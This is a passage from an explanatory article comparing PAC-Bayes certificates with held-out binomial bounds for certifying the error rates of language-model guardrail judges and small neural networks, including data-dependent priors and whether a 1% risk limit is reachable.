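| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 100% | 14–15% |

Getting any certificate from 792 examples is an achievement for this kind of bound, but the certified judges are less accurate than the uncertified ones. On Egida, the compressed judges make roughly one and a half to two times as many errors for most models. Standard LoRA gets no certificate even with 300,000 examples, because its description is too long rather than because it performs badly.

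The certificates also assume that the original guardrail model was fixed without using the certification examples. All four benchmarks are public, so this is hard to guarantee. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of the benchmarks being in the models' training data.

### Comparison with held-out data

Lamb and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes certificates from the full training set with bounds from sample splitting, in which they held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples. With very small held-out sets, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates when about 10% of the examples were held out on those two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two were always within three points of each other.

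The held-out bounds became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds at roughly 80 examples on Egida, 130 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis. Certifying a 1% limit with a held-out test takes at least 299 examples, so PAC-Bayes was tighter only at sample sizes too small for a held-out test to certify that limit.

The comparison is also somewhat unfavourable to held-out data, because the researchers used a looser formula than the exact binomial bound. If a judge makes 12 errors on 79 held-out examples, their formula gives an upper bound of 27% on its error rate, while the exact bound is 23%.

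The paper's own test results suggest an even larger gap. On Egida, the best standard LoRA version of one judge, Qwen3Guard 4B, got 17 of 196 test examples wrong. After a union-bound correction for the six versions tried, the exact bound on its risk is 14.7%. The PAC-Bayes certificate for the compressed version of the same judge is 36.1%. The test-set bound uses 196 labels that the certificate doesn't, but adding them to the 792 training labels would lower the certificate by only a few percentage points.

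PAC-Bayes is more competitive as a way to choose a model. For one judge, Lamb and colleagues selected an adaptor either by its certificate or by its error on a 10% validation set. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the test error was 21.7% when they selected by certificate and 20.9% when they selected by validation error.

### The dispute over small samples

Two earlier studies disagree about whether PAC-Bayes bounds or held-out bounds are tighter when data are scarce. Foong and colleagues used simulated classification problems with 30 examples and a single input variable. They trained a separate learning algorithm for each kind of bound on 80,000 practice problems, to make each bound as tight as possible. PAC-Bayes was slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common approximation for held-out data, but the exact binomial bound was the tightest, with 12 examples used for training and 18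 for testing.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, found the reverse. They trained neural networks on four real datasets and removed up to 98% of the data, which left 92 examples in Spambase and 75 in Bioresponse. The held-out bounds on the error rate for these two datasets were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse.

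Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different data and training methods. The way each study divided its data probably matters at least as much. In the neural-network study, the held-out bound used 10% of the examples, which is only eight or nine in the smallest datasets. Even a perfect score on nine examples gives an upper bound of 31% on the error rate at the study's confidence level, so no network could have matched the PAC-Bayes result on Spambase. The PAC-Bayes bound used between 20% and 50% of the examples, and the researchers reported whichever share gave the best certificate, without correcting for trying several. They found similar results when they held out 20%, but that is still at most 18 examples in the smallest datasets. Foong and colleagues allowed the same range of shares for both kinds of bound.

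The 2026 results fit this explanation, since PAC-Bayes won with tiny held-out sets and lost with moderate ones on three of the four benchmarks. They don't settle the dispute for models trained from scratch, because a guardrail model is already capable and loses little when a tenth of its training examples go to testing. In the simulations by Foong and colleagues, the held-out method gave the tightest certificate but a much worse model, with about twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes one. A developer who must stay below a limit needs a certificate tight enough to allow release, but one who mostly wants an accurate model may be hurt more by losing training data than by a looser certificate.

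### Priors built from data

A prior fixed without any data has to anticipate where training will end up, and for a neural network it usually fails. The developer can instead build the prior from part of the data. The steps are:

1. Train a prior on m of the n examples.
2. Starting from that prior, train the posterior on all n examples.
3. Compute the bound on the n − m examples that the prior did not use.

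Using all n examples in the last step would invalidate the guarantee, because the prior must be independent of the examples used to measure the risk. A data-dependent prior therefore requires choosing a split ratio again. Using more data for the prior reduces the divergence but leaves fewer examples for the bound.

In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) proved that a prior built from data is sometimes essential. In a constructed problem with 100 examples, even the best possible prior that used no data gave a vacuous bound. A prior that used the first 24 examples gave a bound of about 15%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, priors built from data gave a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier result.

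In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues varied the share of the data used for the prior. The table gives their certificates on five of the six datasets and omits the sixth because its published figures appear to contain a misprint.

| Dataset | Training examples | No data in prior | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
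| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| Human activity | 8,200 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

Using 50% or 75% of the data to build the prior was best or close to it on every dataset, and any prior built from data beat one built without it. Only on MNIST was 90% best, and there it still left 6,000 examples for the bound, compared with 300 on Bioresponse. As with ordinary splitting, the number of examples left for certification matters more than the percentage.

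These certificates are also close to ordinary held-out tests. When half of the data was used to train the prior, the divergence between prior and posterior was roughly one bit or less on every dataset. The second stage of training had barely changed the model, so the bound was almost a test of the prior on fresh examples, with the ln(2√n) term added.

Several methods try to build the prior from data and still use those examples in the certificate. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) builds one prior from each half of the sample and adds the two divergences, much like cross-fitting. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) updates the prior in stages. At each stage it bounds how much the new model's loss exceeds a scaled-down version of the previous model's loss, so earlier examples still count towards the certificate. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) builds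 the prior from the whole sample with the kind of stable procedure described in the previous section, but the best level of stability is often hard to reach in practice.

### Whether the bounds can certify a 1% limit

None of the certificates above is below 1%. The lowest error certificate for a language-model judge is 16.9%, and the lowest for a small neural network is a little over 2%. This is partly because the models have error rates above 1%, but the bounds would be too loose even for much safer models. The next table applies three bounds to the 1,000 prompts. The middle row is the Chernoff bound, which is the PAC-Bayes bound for a single model without the ln(2√n) term.

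| Bound | One candidate: harmful responses allowed | Power at 0.2% risk | 8 candidates: harmful responses allowed | Power at 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Occam) | 4 | 95% | 2 | 68% |
| Chernoff | 3 | 86% | 1 | 41% |
| PAC-Bayes | 0 | 14% | 0 | 14% |

Refining the usual proofs can close only part of this gap. Foong and colleagues proved that the general theorem behind most PAC-Bayes results cannot yield a bound that is tighter, on average, than the version without the extra term. Matching the exact binomial test would require a new method of proof.

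To certify a 1% risk limit for an 80-bit adaptor on the same examples used to train it, a developer would need about 7,050 examples without a single error. An adaptor with a risk of 0.2% would make about 14 errors on that set. If the observed error rate were 0.2%, the developer would need about 14,800 examples. With 7,050 examples, the developer could instead train on 6,000 and test on the other 1,050, and an adaptor with a risk of 0.2% would then pass about 98% of the time. The developer could also use an ordinary LoRA adaptor, since its description length would no longer affect the certificate.

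*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from ordinary train/test splits. The useful part of this theory for the 8 finished candidates is the exact Occam bound, which amounts to the unequal division of δ described earlier. The full PAC-Bayes bound makes more sense when the limit is loose, perhaps 30% or 40%, and the developer can't spare even a hundred examples for testing.
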